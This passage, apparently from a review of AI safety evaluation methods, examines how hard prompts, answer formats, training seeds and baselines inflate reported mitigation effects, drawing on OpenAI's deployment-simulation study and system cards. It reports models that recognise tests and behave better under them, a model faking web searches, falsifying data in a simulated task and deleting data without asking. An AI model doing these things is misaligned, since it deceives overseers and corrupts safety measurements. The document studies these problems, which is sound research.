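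In September 2026, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) still included the warning and the statement that OpenAI built the tests around its models' failures. OpenAI also cautions against comparing scores from different cards, because its policies, graders and data change. It says the lower scores of GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 on a separate set of jailbreak prompts are expected, since the prompts were designed to break earlier models. OpenAI thus directly acknowledges that a test can put the older model at a disadvantage, and it would have been useful to say the same about the August model in 2025.

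OpenAI's *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026), published in October, has sections on the challenging prompts, the simulated users and the newer MentalHealthBench. OpenAI's *Introducing MentalHealthBench* (2026) says that most earlier evaluations focused on emergencies, and presents the new test as covering a wider range of realistic conversations. Extreme cases should therefore dominate the new test less, although realistic conversations are not necessarily a random sample of traffic.

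### Which figures reached the public

News coverage of the October 2025 update used both the traffic estimates and the test scores. The Decoder began with the 65% to 80% reduction and then cited the rise from 27% to 92% as a sign of "substantial progress", without mentioning that OpenAI had chosen difficult conversations for the test. City AM's *ChatGPT* also put the 65% to 80% range near the top.

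Windows Central's *OpenAI's staggering mental health crisis revealed* presented the 92% and 27% as the model's compliance rates for people showing signs of psychosis, mania and other severe symptoms. The 27% applies only to conversations chosen because they were likely to go wrong, so OpenAI's report doesn't show that ChatGPT was failing nearly three quarters of such users in August. The article noted that the figures came from automated evaluations, but a reader could still draw that conclusion.

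Even the more conservative traffic figure was easy to misread. TechBriefly's *OpenAI reveals over 1 million users discuss suicide with ChatGPT weekly* (2025) reported that the new model gave desirable responses about 65% more often. OpenAI had reported 65% fewer undesirable responses, which is a different quantity. On the self-harm test, undesirable responses fell by 61%, but desirable ones rose by only 18%, from 77% to 91%. A 65% rise would have been impossible because it would have brought them to 127%.

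## Whether hard test prompts predict changes in real use

OpenAI's hard tests and its traffic estimates gave different results for the same ChatGPT update. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), who work at OpenAI, examined this gap across several releases. They compared models' scores on hard, failure-selected prompts with the failure rates later measured in real conversations. They also tested a new forecasting method, deployment simulation, on the same releases. The hard prompts predicted the direction of a change correctly slightly more than half the time, but they predicted its size poorly.

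### How deployment simulation works

The method replays old conversations with a new model:

1. The researchers draw conversations at random from recent use of the old model. They cut each one off after a user's message, which removes the old model's reply and everything after it.
2. The candidate model, which is not yet released, writes the next reply.
3. An automated audit searches the new replies for unfamiliar kinds of misbehaviour. A judge with fixed instructions counts the known kinds, and the share of replies that fail is the forecast.
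4. After release, the same judge counts failures in the new model's real conversations, and the researchers compare that rate with the forecast.

Nobody picks the conversations for difficulty, so the result is an estimate of the base rate.

Williams and colleagues used about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026. The conversations came from deployments of the "Thinking" versions of GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, which reason before they answer. The judge, GPT-5 Thinking, looked for 20 categories of failure. Eleven were disallowed content, such as hate or help with self-harm, and most of the others were forms of dishonesty, such as inventing the results of a web search.

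The forecasts for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 were retrospective. For GPT-5.4, the team registered its forecasts on March 6, 2026, before the release, and replaced them on April 20 after improving the simulation. The model was already in use by then, but nobody on the team looked at the outcomes until April 21.

### Predicting the direction of a change

The comparison test was OpenAI's Production Benchmarks, which Williams and colleagues call Challenging Prompts because its prompts come from production and had previously induced misbehaviour. It covers nine of the disallowed-content categories, so three changes of model give 27 comparisons.

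| Comparisons | Number | Simulation right | Hard prompts right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real failure rate changed by at least 1.5 times | 13 | 12 (92%) | 7 (54%) |
| Real failure rate changed by less | 14 | 8 (57%) | 9 (64%) |
| All | 27 | 20 (74%) | 16 (59%) |
| All except extremism | 24 | 17 (71%) | 16 (67%) |

The top row contains the study's main result. Three of the hard prompts' six misses in that row were in extremism, where every model failed 0% of the time on the test, so the test predicted no change. That saturation is a weakness, but extremism was also very rare in traffic, at most 2 replies per 100,000 for the first three models, or about four conversations in a sample of 200,000.

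Excluding extremism, the simulation correctly predicted the direction of 9 of the 10 large changes, and the hard prompts correctly predicted 7. The two methods disagreed on only two of those ten, both about violent wrongdoing, which is too little evidence to say how much better the simulation predicts direction. The Decoder's *OpenAI researchers want to predict how often AI models will fail before launch* reports the 92% and 54% figures but omits that they came from 13 comparisons.

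### Predicting the size of a change

The table uses the study's data to compare the effect measured on hard prompts with the effect in real use. It shows the change from GPT-5.1 to GPT-5.2 for every category except extremism.

| Category | Failures on hard prompts | Change | Failures per 100,000 real replies | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hate | 15.9% to 2.1% | −87% | 38.0 to 17.8 | −53% |
| Sexual content involving minors | 8.7% to 0.9% | −90% | 9.4 to 7.2 | −23% |
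| Non-violent wrongdoing | 16.3% to 7.7% | −53% | 23.6 to 13.2 | −44% |
| Harassment | 29.4% to 19.0% | −35% | 70.4 to 56.0 | −20% |
| Self-harm | 7.2% to 4.7% | −35% | 5.5 to 5.0 | −9% |
| Graphic violence | 14.5% to 9.1% | −37% | 11.3 to 11.4 | +1% |
| Violent wrongdoing | 4.1% to 2.1% | −49% | 19.7 to 24.9 | +26% |
| Sexual content | 6.6% to 3.9% | −41% | 53.0 to 88.7 | +67% |

The improvement was larger on the hard prompts than in real use in all eight categories, and three categories showed no improvement in real use. For hate, the reduction was 13.8 percentage points on the hard prompts, nearly 700 times as large as the 0.02-point reduction in real use. With about 200,000 conversations per model, only the real-use changes for hate, non-violent wrongdoing and sexual content are clearly larger than chance would produce, so the others could be noise.

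Newer models don't always do better on hard prompts. GPT-5.1 did worse on them than GPT-5 in all eight categories, but its failure rate in real use was higher than GPT-5's in four categories and lower in the other four. GPT-5.1 may have done worse on the hard prompts than the models before and after it because some of the prompts came from its own failures, though this is only a guess.

The hard-prompt scores also changed between publications. The scores in the table come from OpenAI's card for GPT-5.4. In the GPT-5.5 card, published in April 2026, OpenAI reported GPT-5.2's failure rate for hate as 7.3% instead of 2.1%, while GPT-5.4's rate was still 5.7%. The older scores correctly predict that hateful replies would become more common with GPT-5.4, but the newer scores predict a decrease. The prediction for sexual content involving minors reverses in the same way. The two cards cover eight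 of the 13 large changes, and the hard prompts predict four of those correctly with the older scores but only two with the newer ones. OpenAI warns that it scores the latest versions of older models and that the tests vary somewhat.

The judge's scores can also be misleading. GPT-5.5 failed 13.2% of the hate prompts, more than twice GPT-5.4's rate, but OpenAI found that the score was due to requests to translate hateful text, which its policies allow.

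### Predicting the failure rate itself

Williams and colleagues also converted the hard-prompt scores into forecasts of real failure rates. For each category they fitted the line

log q = α log x + β,

where x is a model's failure rate on the hard prompts and q is its rate in traffic. They fitted it to the three earlier models and then used it for GPT-5.4. Three points are very few for a line with two free parameters, so a poor forecast could come from the fit as well as the prompts. For example, GPT-5.4 never failed the prompts on non-violent wrongdoing, and the line turned this into a forecast of 0.7 failures per 100,000 replies. The real rate was 11.4, and the simulation had forecast 12.0.

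The researchers scored each forecast by how improbable it made the observed count. If a forecast is p and the judge finds K failures in N replies, the score is

−[K log p + (N − K) log(1 − p)] / N,

and a lower score is better. The simulation beat the hard prompts in 6 of 9 categories. Its average advantage had a p-value of 0.047, but the team doesn't count this as confirmation because it had corrected an error in the hard-prompt forecasts after seeing the outcomes. With the forecasts registered before release, the p-value was 0.13.

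A much simpler forecast is that GPT-5.4 would fail at the same rate as GPT-5.2. The simulation did better than this forecast in 11 of 20 categories, but its average score was slightly worse. Williams and colleagues point out that the simulation did better in 8 of the 11 categories where the rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5. That result is partly guaranteed, because a forecast of no change must do badly where the change was large. A developer also doesn't know in advance which categories those will be.

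The study's correlation of 0.91 between forecast and real rates, on a logarithmic scale, should be read with the same caution. For GPT-5.4 alone, the published figures give a correlation of about 0.88, but using GPT-5.2's rates as the forecast gives 0.87. Both are high because some failures are always far more common than others, and any sensible forecast will reflect that.

OpenAI's research summary *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports a median error of a factor of 1.5. The worst error was for "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its browser as a calculator while acting as if it had run a search. The simulation predicted that this would fall from 11.0 to 1.7 per 100,000 replies with GPT-5.4, but it rose to 35.2, 21 times the forecast. The simulation also predicted that replies encouraging emotional reliance would fall slightly, from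 12.6 to 10.6, but the real rate rose to 32.1.

To find the source of such errors, Williams and colleagues had GPT-5.4 replay its own conversations. This meant the users' messages came from the right period, so any remaining gap between the simulated and real rates had to come from the simulated environment or sampling noise. The environment caused most of the largest errors. They estimate that without it, the worst error would have been a factor of about 2.5.

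### What this implies for testing a mitigation

The study compares successive models, and each release changes many things at once, so it can't show how much any single mitigation contributed. It also can't show whether hard prompts would exaggerate the effect of a filter as they exaggerated the improvement from GPT-5.1 to GPT-5.2. But it does give good reason not to treat a reduction in failures on prompts chosen because models failed on them as a forecast of the reduction in real use.

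Comparing traffic before and after a release doesn't isolate the effect of the new model either. Williams and colleagues found that the typical failure rate varied more from week to week under one model than between successive models, partly because OpenAI changed system prompts and other settings while a model was in use. A fall in traffic failures after an update, like the one OpenAI reported in October 2025, could therefore come partly from a change in what users were asking.

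A developer could avoid this by replaying the same conversations with and without the mitigation. OpenAI did something close to this in the GPT-5.6 card. It compared simulations of GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.5, so that errors in the simulation would affect both. Most categories showed no clear difference, but disallowed sexual content rose from 0.05% to 0.07% of replies. OpenAI tested each category at the 10% significance level without correcting for the number of tests, so ten comparisons could produce about one false alarm.

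Replay also has limits. Williams and colleagues tested it on one developer's chat product and left out business customers, programmers' direct access to the models and conversations with attached files. They simulated only one reply per conversation, so the method can't show how a user and a model might worsen each other's behavior over many turns, although early experiments with more turns didn't noticeably improve the forecasts. The same judge scored the simulated and real replies, so if it misses half the failures in both, the forecast will look accurate even though the true failure rate is twice as high.

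Simulations can't reliably detect very rare failures. OpenAI puts the limit in these experiments at about 1 in 200,000 messages. A failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations has about a 10% chance of appearing in a simulation of one million. Finding such failures still requires hard prompts and deliberate attacks.

### Models that recognise a test

A mitigated model may also look better in a test than in use because it recognises the test. Suppose a model fails on a share f of prompts when it believes a conversation is real, but never fails when it recognises a test, which happens on a share s of prompts. Its measured failure rate is then

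(1 − s) × f.

A mitigation might leave f at 20% but raise s from 2% to 40%. The measured rate would then fall from 19.6% to 12%, an apparent reduction of 39%. But the model would still fail in 20% of real conversations, provided it never mistakes them for tests.

In *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, a talk published by FAR.AI, the head of the safety group Apollo Research reports that some alignment training of OpenAI's o3 model at least doubled how often it showed awareness of being tested. OpenAI has written that such awareness has already influenced alignment test results.

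Williams and colleagues measured how recognisable tests are by showing conversations to GPT-5.2 and asking whether each was real or a test. It labelled 98.9% to 100% of conventional tests as tests, compared with 5.4% of real conversations and 5.1% of simulated ones. The researchers also looked for reasoning about how the model was being graded or overseen, which appeared in 62% to 76% of samples from two groups of alignment tests and in 0.12% of real conversations. Simulated conversations were close to real ones on this measure too.

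Those conventional tests included exam questions and coding tasks, which GPT-5.2 recognised as tests mainly by their format. Challenging Prompts was not among them, and its conversations come from real users. Test awareness is therefore unlikely to explain why the hard prompts predicted changes in real use poorly. The way OpenAI selected the prompts is a more plausible explanation.

Replay is easier for a model to recognise when the task involves tools, because researchers can't let an unreleased model act on live systems and must have another language model invent the tools' responses. In the card for GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI reports replaying 54,218 of its employees' coding tasks with Astra and the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra's reasoning showed awareness of being tested in 9.6% of cases and Sol's in 2.8%, compared with 0.76% in the original traffic, which came from several models.

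Serious misbehaviour, such as deleting stored data without asking, fell 53%, from 73 cases with Sol to 34 with Astra. When OpenAI left out the tasks on which either model had shown awareness of being tested, the reduction was about 57%, so awareness that the models expressed in their reasoning doesn't explain the improvement. But a model can recognise a test without writing this down, and OpenAI found that Astra's reasoning revealed less about its misbehaviour than earlier models' did.

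The same card reports a much larger effect from an artificial test. Apollo Research gave the models a simulated research task, in which Sol falsified data in 36 of 100 runs and Astra in 17 of 10,000, a reduction of 99.5%. But across Apollo's tests, Astra voiced awareness of being evaluated in 41% to 51% of samples, depending on how long it was set to reason. Apollo concluded that the low rates were not substantial evidence about Astra's alignment, given this awareness and the short testing period.

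### Public conversations and outside checks

Researchers outside the large AI companies can't replay private traffic, so Williams and colleagues repeated the simulation with 100,000 conversations from WildChat, a public collection from 2023 and 2024 whose users agreed to share their chats in return for free access to ChatGPT. The forecasts were off by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 for recent private traffic. The WildChat forecasts were right about which of two models would do better in a category 64% of the time, and guessing would be right 50% of the time.

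*Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026) extended this test to five OpenAI models and found a correlation of 0.65 between WildChat and production rates, with 95% of the forecasts within a factor of about 11. The errors were far larger for six categories connected to tool use and longer tasks, as expected given that about two thirds of the WildChat conversations had at most two user messages. Outsiders can therefore reasonably use WildChat to check whether a mitigation has any effect on ordinary chat, but it is a weak basis for estimating an exact rate or for testing agents.

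Sheahan and Carroll also used 10,000 WildChat prompts to compare models from four companies. Their ranking of 11 models almost matched one from Petri, Anthropic's tool for testing models in invented high-stakes scenarios. Sheahan and Carroll suggest that common faults, such as poor judgement about refusals, drive both rankings. This is a more cautious explanation than the alternative, that ordinary conversations reveal something about behaviour in dangerous situations.

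No independent team appears to have replicated the study by early December 2026. The nearest outside work is *Screen Before You Serve* (2026), which describes how the bank Nubank uses simulated conversations to screen customer-service agents. Nubank still uses live results to decide whether to deploy an agent, and sees the simulation more as a development aid than as a reproduction of real use. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, reviewing the GPT-5.6 card, welcomed OpenAI's shift from hard prompts to estimates for production traffic because he thinks typical behaviour matters more for most kinds of disallowed content.

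OpenAI's follow-up is also incomplete. It published a forecast for GPT-5.5 but changed the simulation so much that it could no longer compare the forecast fairly with the outcome. In July 2026, it said it would prioritize such checks in future cards, but in September it again reported scores on hard prompts as its disallowed content results in the GPT-6 Astra card.

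## Effects that cannot be checked because test conditions were not reported

Readers can recalculate most of the effects described so far because the researchers published failure rates for both models and enough detail about the test. Many safety claims are published with less information. If a developer leaves out the answer format, the usual variation between runs, or the result without the mitigation, readers can't tell a real effect from a change in the test.

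### Results before and after mitigation

*AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations* (Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues, 2025) reviewed what six developers had disclosed about dangerous capabilities, such as helping to make chemical weapons. Only OpenAI had clearly published results both with and without mitigations.

| Developer and model | Without mitigations | With mitigations |
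|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, o1 | Yes | Yes |
| Anthropic, Claude 3 and 3.5 | Yes | No |
| Google, Gemini 1.5 | No | Yes |
| Meta, Llama 3.1 | Unclear | Unclear |
| Alibaba, Qwen2 | No | A brief refusal test |
| DeepSeek, V3 | No | No |

Anthropic tested "low-refusal" versions of Claude without stating how often those versions refused requests. Meta tested models "without guardrails" for cyberattack skills, but those models still refused some requests. A baseline measured on a model that still refuses requests is probably too low by an unknown amount, which makes these published results hard to interpret.

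Results with and without mitigations can each mislead when reported alone. Suppose a deployed model gives useful answers to 5% of dangerous requests. If it would answer 80% without its mitigations, they prevent most of the useful answers, but anyone who steals the model or trains the refusals away gets a dangerous system. If it would answer only 6%, because it knows little chemistry, the 5% is almost no evidence that the mitigations work. The unmitigated result alone shows how dangerous the model is without mitigations, but not how much of that danger they remove.

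Bowen and colleagues illustrate this with four models from 2024. They estimated each model's knowledge from about 400 multiple-choice chemistry questions in WMDP. To measure its willingness to help, they had GPT-4o turn the questions into open requests and kept the 39 that a safety classifier labelled unsafe.

| Model | Accuracy on chemistry questions | Dangerous requests answered |
|---|---|---|
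| GPT-4o | 70–75% | 50% |
| o1 | 70–75% | 10–15% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 55% | 10–15% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 45% | 10–15% |

o1 looks as safe as Claude and Gemini judged by refusals alone, but as dangerous as GPT-4o judged by knowledge alone. Bowen and colleagues conclude that if society should accept at most 60% accuracy, GPT-4o needed stronger mitigations before any deployment. At that limit, OpenAI could offer o1 through its own servers if it protected the weights, and Claude and Gemini might be safe even if anyone could download them. With a limit of 80%, all four might be fit to deploy, but GPT-4o's willingness to help would still be a warning about more capable successors.

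However, the example can't show how much the mitigations achieved. Both columns come from deployed models because the researchers had no access to unmitigated versions. Nobody outside the companies knows how many of the 39 requests each model would have answered without its safeguards. The sample is also small, since 10% and 15% of 39 requests are about four and six.

Bowen and colleagues could estimate knowledge from deployed models because those models almost never refused multiple-choice questions. This method no longer works for every model. In the GPT-6 Astra card, OpenAI describes a test of 60 multiple-choice questions on practical know-how for creating biological threats. Astra scored 63%, below OpenAI's warning threshold of 80%, but its score rose to 90% when OpenAI counted refusals as correct answers.

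The adjustment changed 16 answers from wrong to right. Astra may not have known all 16, so 90% is an upper bound. If it had guessed randomly on those questions, it would have scored about 70%. SecureBio, a nonprofit that tested Astra separately, leaves refused questions out of its scores. If the 16 were the only refusals, that method would give 38 out of 44, or 86%. The same responses can therefore score above or below the threshold, depending on how the tester treats refusals.

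For its tests of more advanced biological design, OpenAI also ran a helpful-only version of Astra. On one protein test, the helpful-only version scored 0.35 and the ordinary one 0.40. On a test of how viruses enter cells, the helpful-only version scored higher, at 0.45 against 0.42. Refusals can't explain the helpful-only version's lower score on the protein test, because it doesn't refuse. As Bowen and colleagues point out, developers often train refusals and other skills together, so they may have to build a helpful-only version specially. Its results can then differ from the ordinary model's for reasons unrelated to the mitigation.

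For at least some tests, Anthropic now reports results for both a helpful-only version and the fully trained model. Its card for Claude Opus 5 says that the helpful-only version was well below the capability needed to run an online influence campaign by itself, and that the fully trained version refused. Those refusals can't have prevented a campaign that the model was unable to run. Anthropic also found that safety instructions in the system prompt improved how Opus 5 handled harmful requests, and reports the same for Mythos 5.1. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 can be compared even more directly, because they are the same model, released with extra safeguards as Fable 5 and with some of them lifted as Mythos 5.

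Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) sets its danger levels by what models could do "without additional mitigations", so testing a model that refuses can't show that the model is below such a level. The word "additional" leaves open how much safety training the baseline model may have. According to Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety* page, the model cards only summarise the results, and the full results are in separate safety reports.

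Other disclosures give less detail. xAI's *Grok 4 Fast Model Card* (2025) states that "our mitigations are able to curtail a majority of the risk". This implies a relative reduction above 50%, and checking it requires the failure rates on the same requests with and without the mitigations. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) compared seven developers that July. It rated Anthropic's biological and chemical results as highly detailed and Google DeepMind's as moderately detailed, but found none for DeepSeek R1.

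A mitigation's effect cannot be calculated from one rate, whether or not that rate is enough to justify a release. A developer might argue that it is enough, because refusals hardly matter if the unmitigated model can't do serious harm, and hidden abilities matter less if the deployed model reliably refuses. Bowen and colleagues reply that the developer still needs to know whether its refusals will hold when a later model is more dangerous, and what happens if someone gets around them. They accept that making a helpful-only version of the model creates a security risk.

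### Multiple choice and free answers

Publishing both rates isn't enough if the two models had to answer in different formats. Gringras (2026) ran into this problem in *Safety Under Scaffolding*, a study of scaffolds, the software that organises a model's work into steps. The study gave 2,617 test items to six models in four set-ups, for 62,808 results. One set-up sent the item straight to the model. The other three added step-by-step reasoning, added a critic that reviewed the answer, or split the task into parts and combined the results.

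The items tested social bias, truthfulness, excessive refusals and sycophancy, the tendency to agree with whatever the user believes. The scaffold that split the task seemed to make models less safe. They gave safe answers 65.5% of the time with it, compared with 72.8% when asked directly. The other two scaffolds changed the rate by less than one percentage point.

Most of the items were multiple-choice questions, but when Gringras traced what the splitting scaffold passed on, the answer options reached at most 4% of the calls that worked on the parts. To measure the effect of the format alone, Gringras then gave five models 220 items with and without answer options, both directly and through the splitting scaffold.

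| Test | Safe or correct, multiple choice | Safe or correct, free answers | Difference | Apparent change in failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy | 33.7% | 53.3% | +19.6 points | −30% |
| Social bias | 83.0% | 99.2% | +16.2 points | −95% |
| Truthfulness | 79.3% | 85.0% | +5.7 points | −28% |
| Facts about AI | 77.0% | 76.0% | −1.0 point | +4% |
| General knowledge | 85.4% | 76.2% | −9.2 points | +63% |

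A developer who tested an old model with multiple choice and a new one with free answers could report 95% fewer biased responses even if the models were identical. The opposite switch would understate a real improvement. If a mitigation halved sycophancy, but the developer measured the baseline with free answers and the mitigated model with multiple choice, failures would fall from 46.7% to about 33.2%, a reduction of 29%. A reader who didn't know the formats couldn't detect either error.

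The format matters for different reasons on different tests. In the bias test, 32 of the 60 passages don't contain enough information to answer the question, and free answers leave room to explain that. Those passages produced 76% of the gap. This doesn't fully explain the gap, because the multiple-choice version also treats "unknown" as the safe answer for those passages. In the sycophancy test, the options show the model the flattering answer. In the general knowledge test, seeing the correct answer among the options helps the model.

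Scoring could also contribute, because a program can read off a letter but a free answer has to be interpreted by a person or a model. The score on facts about AI barely changed, which is evidence against a general bias towards free answers. A second judge agreed with 91% of the study's scores and was 4 points stricter overall. If the study's extra leniency fell mostly on free answers, it could account for much of the truthfulness gap, but not the two larger gaps.

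Using one format throughout makes a comparison fair, but the result still depends on the format. On sycophancy, GPT-5.2 beat Claude Opus 4.6 with multiple choice (57.1% to 42.1%) but lost with free answers (60.0% to 75.0%).

Gringras also changed the splitting scaffold so that it passed the options to every part of the task, and retested five models on bias and truthfulness items.

| Model | Share of loss recovered | Asked directly | Task split, options kept | Task split, options lost |
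|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 89% | 89.0% | 87.5% | 75.0% |
| Mistral Large 2 | 73% | 79.5% | 74.5% | 61.5% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 64% | 76.3% | 65.5% | 45.9% |
| GPT-5.2 | 40% | 82.2% | 73.5% | 67.7% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | – | 74.3% | 66.0% | 69.3% |

Opus lost 14 points when the scaffold dropped the options and regained 12.5 when it kept them. The range of 40% to 89% excludes Llama, which lost little at first and did slightly worse with the options. The estimates are also imprecise, with a 95% interval of 20% to 58% for GPT-5.2.

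Models looked safer when they answered freely but less safe when the scaffold left the options out of its earlier steps, because its last step still had to choose a letter. A model working on one part could correctly conclude that the passage didn't settle the question, but the final answer then had to match an option the model hadn't been shown at that step.

Some of the loss remained after Gringras restored the options, so splitting a task may do some real harm. But in the 220-item test, splitting typically changed results by less than 2 points within either format, which is hard to reconcile with the larger losses that remained for DeepSeek and GPT-5.2. The evidence that a change of format can look like a safety effect is therefore stronger than the estimate of how much of this loss the format explains.

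### Variation between runs and the no-effect control

Two models can also differ by chance, even if a developer makes and tests them the same way. In *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned (further trained) small models on ordinary questions and answers. They repeated each run with five random seeds, which control arbitrary choices such as the order of the training examples. In all, they tested 150 saved versions on 440 harmful requests.

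In the most extreme case, a Llama model fulfilled 73% of the requests with one seed and 82% with another, after the same amount of training on the same data. Results also varied across five tests of a single model. Raising the sampling temperature made the Llama models more harmful on average, but results differed so much between seeds that a team testing only one model might have concluded the opposite.

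Suppose a team trains one model without a mitigation and one with it, and the failure rate falls from 82% to 73%. A standard significance test on 440 requests per model gives a p-value of about 0.001, although changing only the random seed could produce the same fall. The test accounts only for chance in the choice of requests, so adding requests would make the team more confident without ruling out the seed as the cause.

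The team needs more training runs. If the failure rate varies between seeds with a standard deviation of 3 points, the difference between two single runs has a margin of error of about 8 points. With five runs of each kind, the margin is about 4 points.

Repeated runs show how much results vary by chance, but they don't separate the effect of a mitigation from the effect of the procedure used to apply it. Further training can change a model's style, coherence and willingness to refuse, regardless of what the training data is meant to teach. A team can measure the procedure's effect with a control change that goes through the same steps but should have no effect on safety. If failures fall by 12 points with the mitigation and by 9 with the control, the mitigation itself accounts for only about 3 points. Duan and colleagues made random edits for the same purpose when checking their detoxification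 method.

Fraser and colleagues made a control of this kind by training a Llama model on its own answers to the usual questions, which taught it almost nothing new but kept the rest of the procedure. The resulting model was far less harmful than versions trained on human-written answers. On one set of questions, it was slightly safer than the original model after one pass through the data and slightly less safe by the end of training. The control therefore had a small effect of its own, which is useful to know when a mitigation's effect is also small.

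A control is especially important when someone else runs part of the procedure. Fraser and colleagues also fine-tuned GPT-4o-mini through OpenAI's service, and it became less harmful, although similar data had made the other models more harmful. They suspect that OpenAI had added safeguards to the service. Anyone testing a mitigation there could have mistaken the effect of those safeguards for an effect of the mitigation, unless they also fine-tuned the model on ordinary data without the mitigation.

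*Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability* (Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues, 2026) reports another way that training can distort a safety test. Some models trained on multiple-choice or true-or-false questions began answering everything in that format, including requests for dangerous help. The judge labelled many of these replies unsafe, even though a single letter cannot help anyone commit a crime.

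This affects their results for SafeLoRA, a method that adjusts the changes made during fine-tuning to preserve a model's earlier safety training. The table shows the share of 1,840 safety questions on which the judge flagged Qwen-4B's response. This share was 27.0% before any fine-tuning.

| Training data | Ordinary fine-tuning | SafeLoRA, most accurate version | Relative reduction | SafeLoRA, least harmful version | Relative reduction |
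|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Science questions, multiple choice | 48.7% | 5.8% | 88% | 4.5% | 91% |
| Science questions with reasoning | 14.2% | 8.3% | 41% | 8.3% | 41% |
| School mathematics | 8.5% | 6.9% | 18% | 6.6% | 22% |
| True-or-false questions | 5.2% | 5.2% | None | 4.5% | 13% |

The 88% reduction probably combines two effects, because SafeLoRA can keep a model coherent as well as safe. Giving the fine-tuned model harmless questions would be one way to check this. If the judge also flags its one-letter replies to those questions, the high baseline doesn't measure harmfulness.

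The comparison with the least harmful SafeLoRA versions also favors SafeLoRA because Vishnubhotla and colleagues chose those versions for their low harmfulness scores but chose the ordinary model for its accuracy. The lowest score across several settings and five stages of training will usually be partly luck. Choosing both models for accuracy avoids this problem, and SafeLoRA's benefit then disappears on the true-or-false data.

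Even the direction of an effect can depend on which questions are used. After training on school mathematics, Llama-8B was less harmful than the original model on one set of safety questions and more harmful on another.

### Marginal risk and the choice of comparison

Developers also use a baseline when they estimate marginal risk, the risk that a new model adds. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* (2025) separates a pre-AI baseline, meaning a world without modern AI (for example, with only the technology of 2023), from a post-AI baseline, which includes the most dangerous models already available. The paper reviews developers' safety policies and finds that developers are inconsistent about which baseline they mean.

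Let r₀ be the risk without AI and rₙ the risk after the nth model. The developer of the nth model reports rₙ − rₙ₋₁ against a post-AI baseline, or rₙ − r₀, the sum of all increases so far, against a pre-AI baseline. Suppose the yearly chance of some disaster is 1% without AI, and each of five models adds 1 percentage point. If the limit on the reported increase is 2 points, all five models pass against a post-AI baseline, although together they raise the risk to 6%. Against a pre-AI baseline, the third model fails because the total increase has reached 3 points.

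A good argument for the post-AI baseline is that withholding a new model prevents little harm if people can already freely download an equally dangerous one. But every developer can make this argument in turn, and it works only if the older model is as easy to misuse as the new one.

Official statements often do not specify what the comparison is. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro FSF Report* looks for cases where the model could provide "meaningful uplift leading to additional expected harm", and the size of any uplift depends on what help people already have. Meta's statement that it had detected no "meaningful uplift" from Llama 3.1, quoted by Bowen and colleagues, is even harder to check because Meta also did not make clear whether it had tested the model with mitigations.

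In OpenAI's card for GPT-6 Astra, the model's results look different depending on whether they are compared with human experts or with an earlier model. On a test of virology troubleshooting, Astra scored 55.8%, against an average of 22.1% for 36 human experts. On another biology test, run by SecureBio, Astra scored 65.9% and the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol scored 66.5%. Neither score measures actual harm, and the tests are different, but a developer could use the first comparison to sound alarming or the second to sound reassuring.

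The baseline also changes how much a mitigation appears to achieve. In the invented example, suppose a safeguard removes 90% of the risk from the fifth model. Compared with a world without AI, the safeguard appears to remove 4.5 of the 5 added points. But attackers can still use the fourth model, which keeps the risk at 5% or more, so the safeguard prevents at most 1 point. A developer that measured its model's risk from the post-AI baseline and its safeguard from the pre-AI baseline could claim to have added 1 point of risk and removed 4.5.

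## What the cases share and what a report should state

The cases in this table cover different kinds of mitigation, but a few choices explain most of the inflated effects. An effect is inflated here if it is larger than the one measured with milder prompts, other wordings, stronger attacks or matched conditions.

| Case | How the prompts were chosen | Whose failures | What was missing | Absolute reduction inflated? | Relative reduction inflated? |
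|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toxicity output filter, toxic prompts | Web text that scored as toxic | Nobody's | Failure rate per response | Yes | No |
| PPLM, toxic prompts | The same | Nobody's | The same | No | No |
| GLOSS, "challenging" prompts | Web text that five models continued with very toxic text | Five older models | Results on unselected prompts | Probably | Unknown |
| New methods compared with UDDIA's published score | Existing test set | Nobody's | Version of the scorer | Yes | Yes |
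| Constitutional Classifiers, synthetic attacks | Disguised questions that got harmful answers | A helpful-only model | Undefended model's results against people who revise attacks | Yes | No |
| Seven prompt-injection defences | Attacks fixed in advance | Nobody's | Fixed attacks on the cases used for adaptive ones | Probably | Probably |
| Unlearning, plain WMDP questions | Expert-written multiple choice | Nobody's | Results after rewording or further training | Yes | Yes |
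| ChatGPT's October 2025 update | Conversations likely to go wrong | Unnamed OpenAI models | Failure rates in traffic | Yes | In two of three areas, cause unclear |
| GPT-5.1 to GPT-5.2 | Real conversations that had gone wrong | Earlier OpenAI models | Which models supplied them | Yes | Yes, though some gaps may be chance |
| SafeLoRA after multiple-choice training | Standard safety questions | Nobody's | Judge's verdicts on one-letter replies to harmless questions | Probably | Probably |

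Hard prompts usually enlarged the absolute reduction, with PPLM as the exception. The relative reduction remained reliable where the prompts were severe but the test was otherwise fair, as with the toxicity filter and Anthropic's synthetic attacks. It was too high mainly where the test also put the unmitigated model at a disadvantage, which can happen when prompts are taken from an older model's failures, or missed failures of the mitigated model, which can happen when attacks are not adapted to the defence. Even in a fair test, a mitigation that works best on extreme prompts would have a larger relative effect on them.

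### Wrong measurements and overbroad claims

Some of these results are wrong even for the prompts the researchers tested. Two identical models can appear to differ if a toxicity score is copied, the baseline comes from the run that selected the prompts, the answer format changes, or the judge is harsher on one model. Careful wording can't correct these results, so someone has to measure the effect again.

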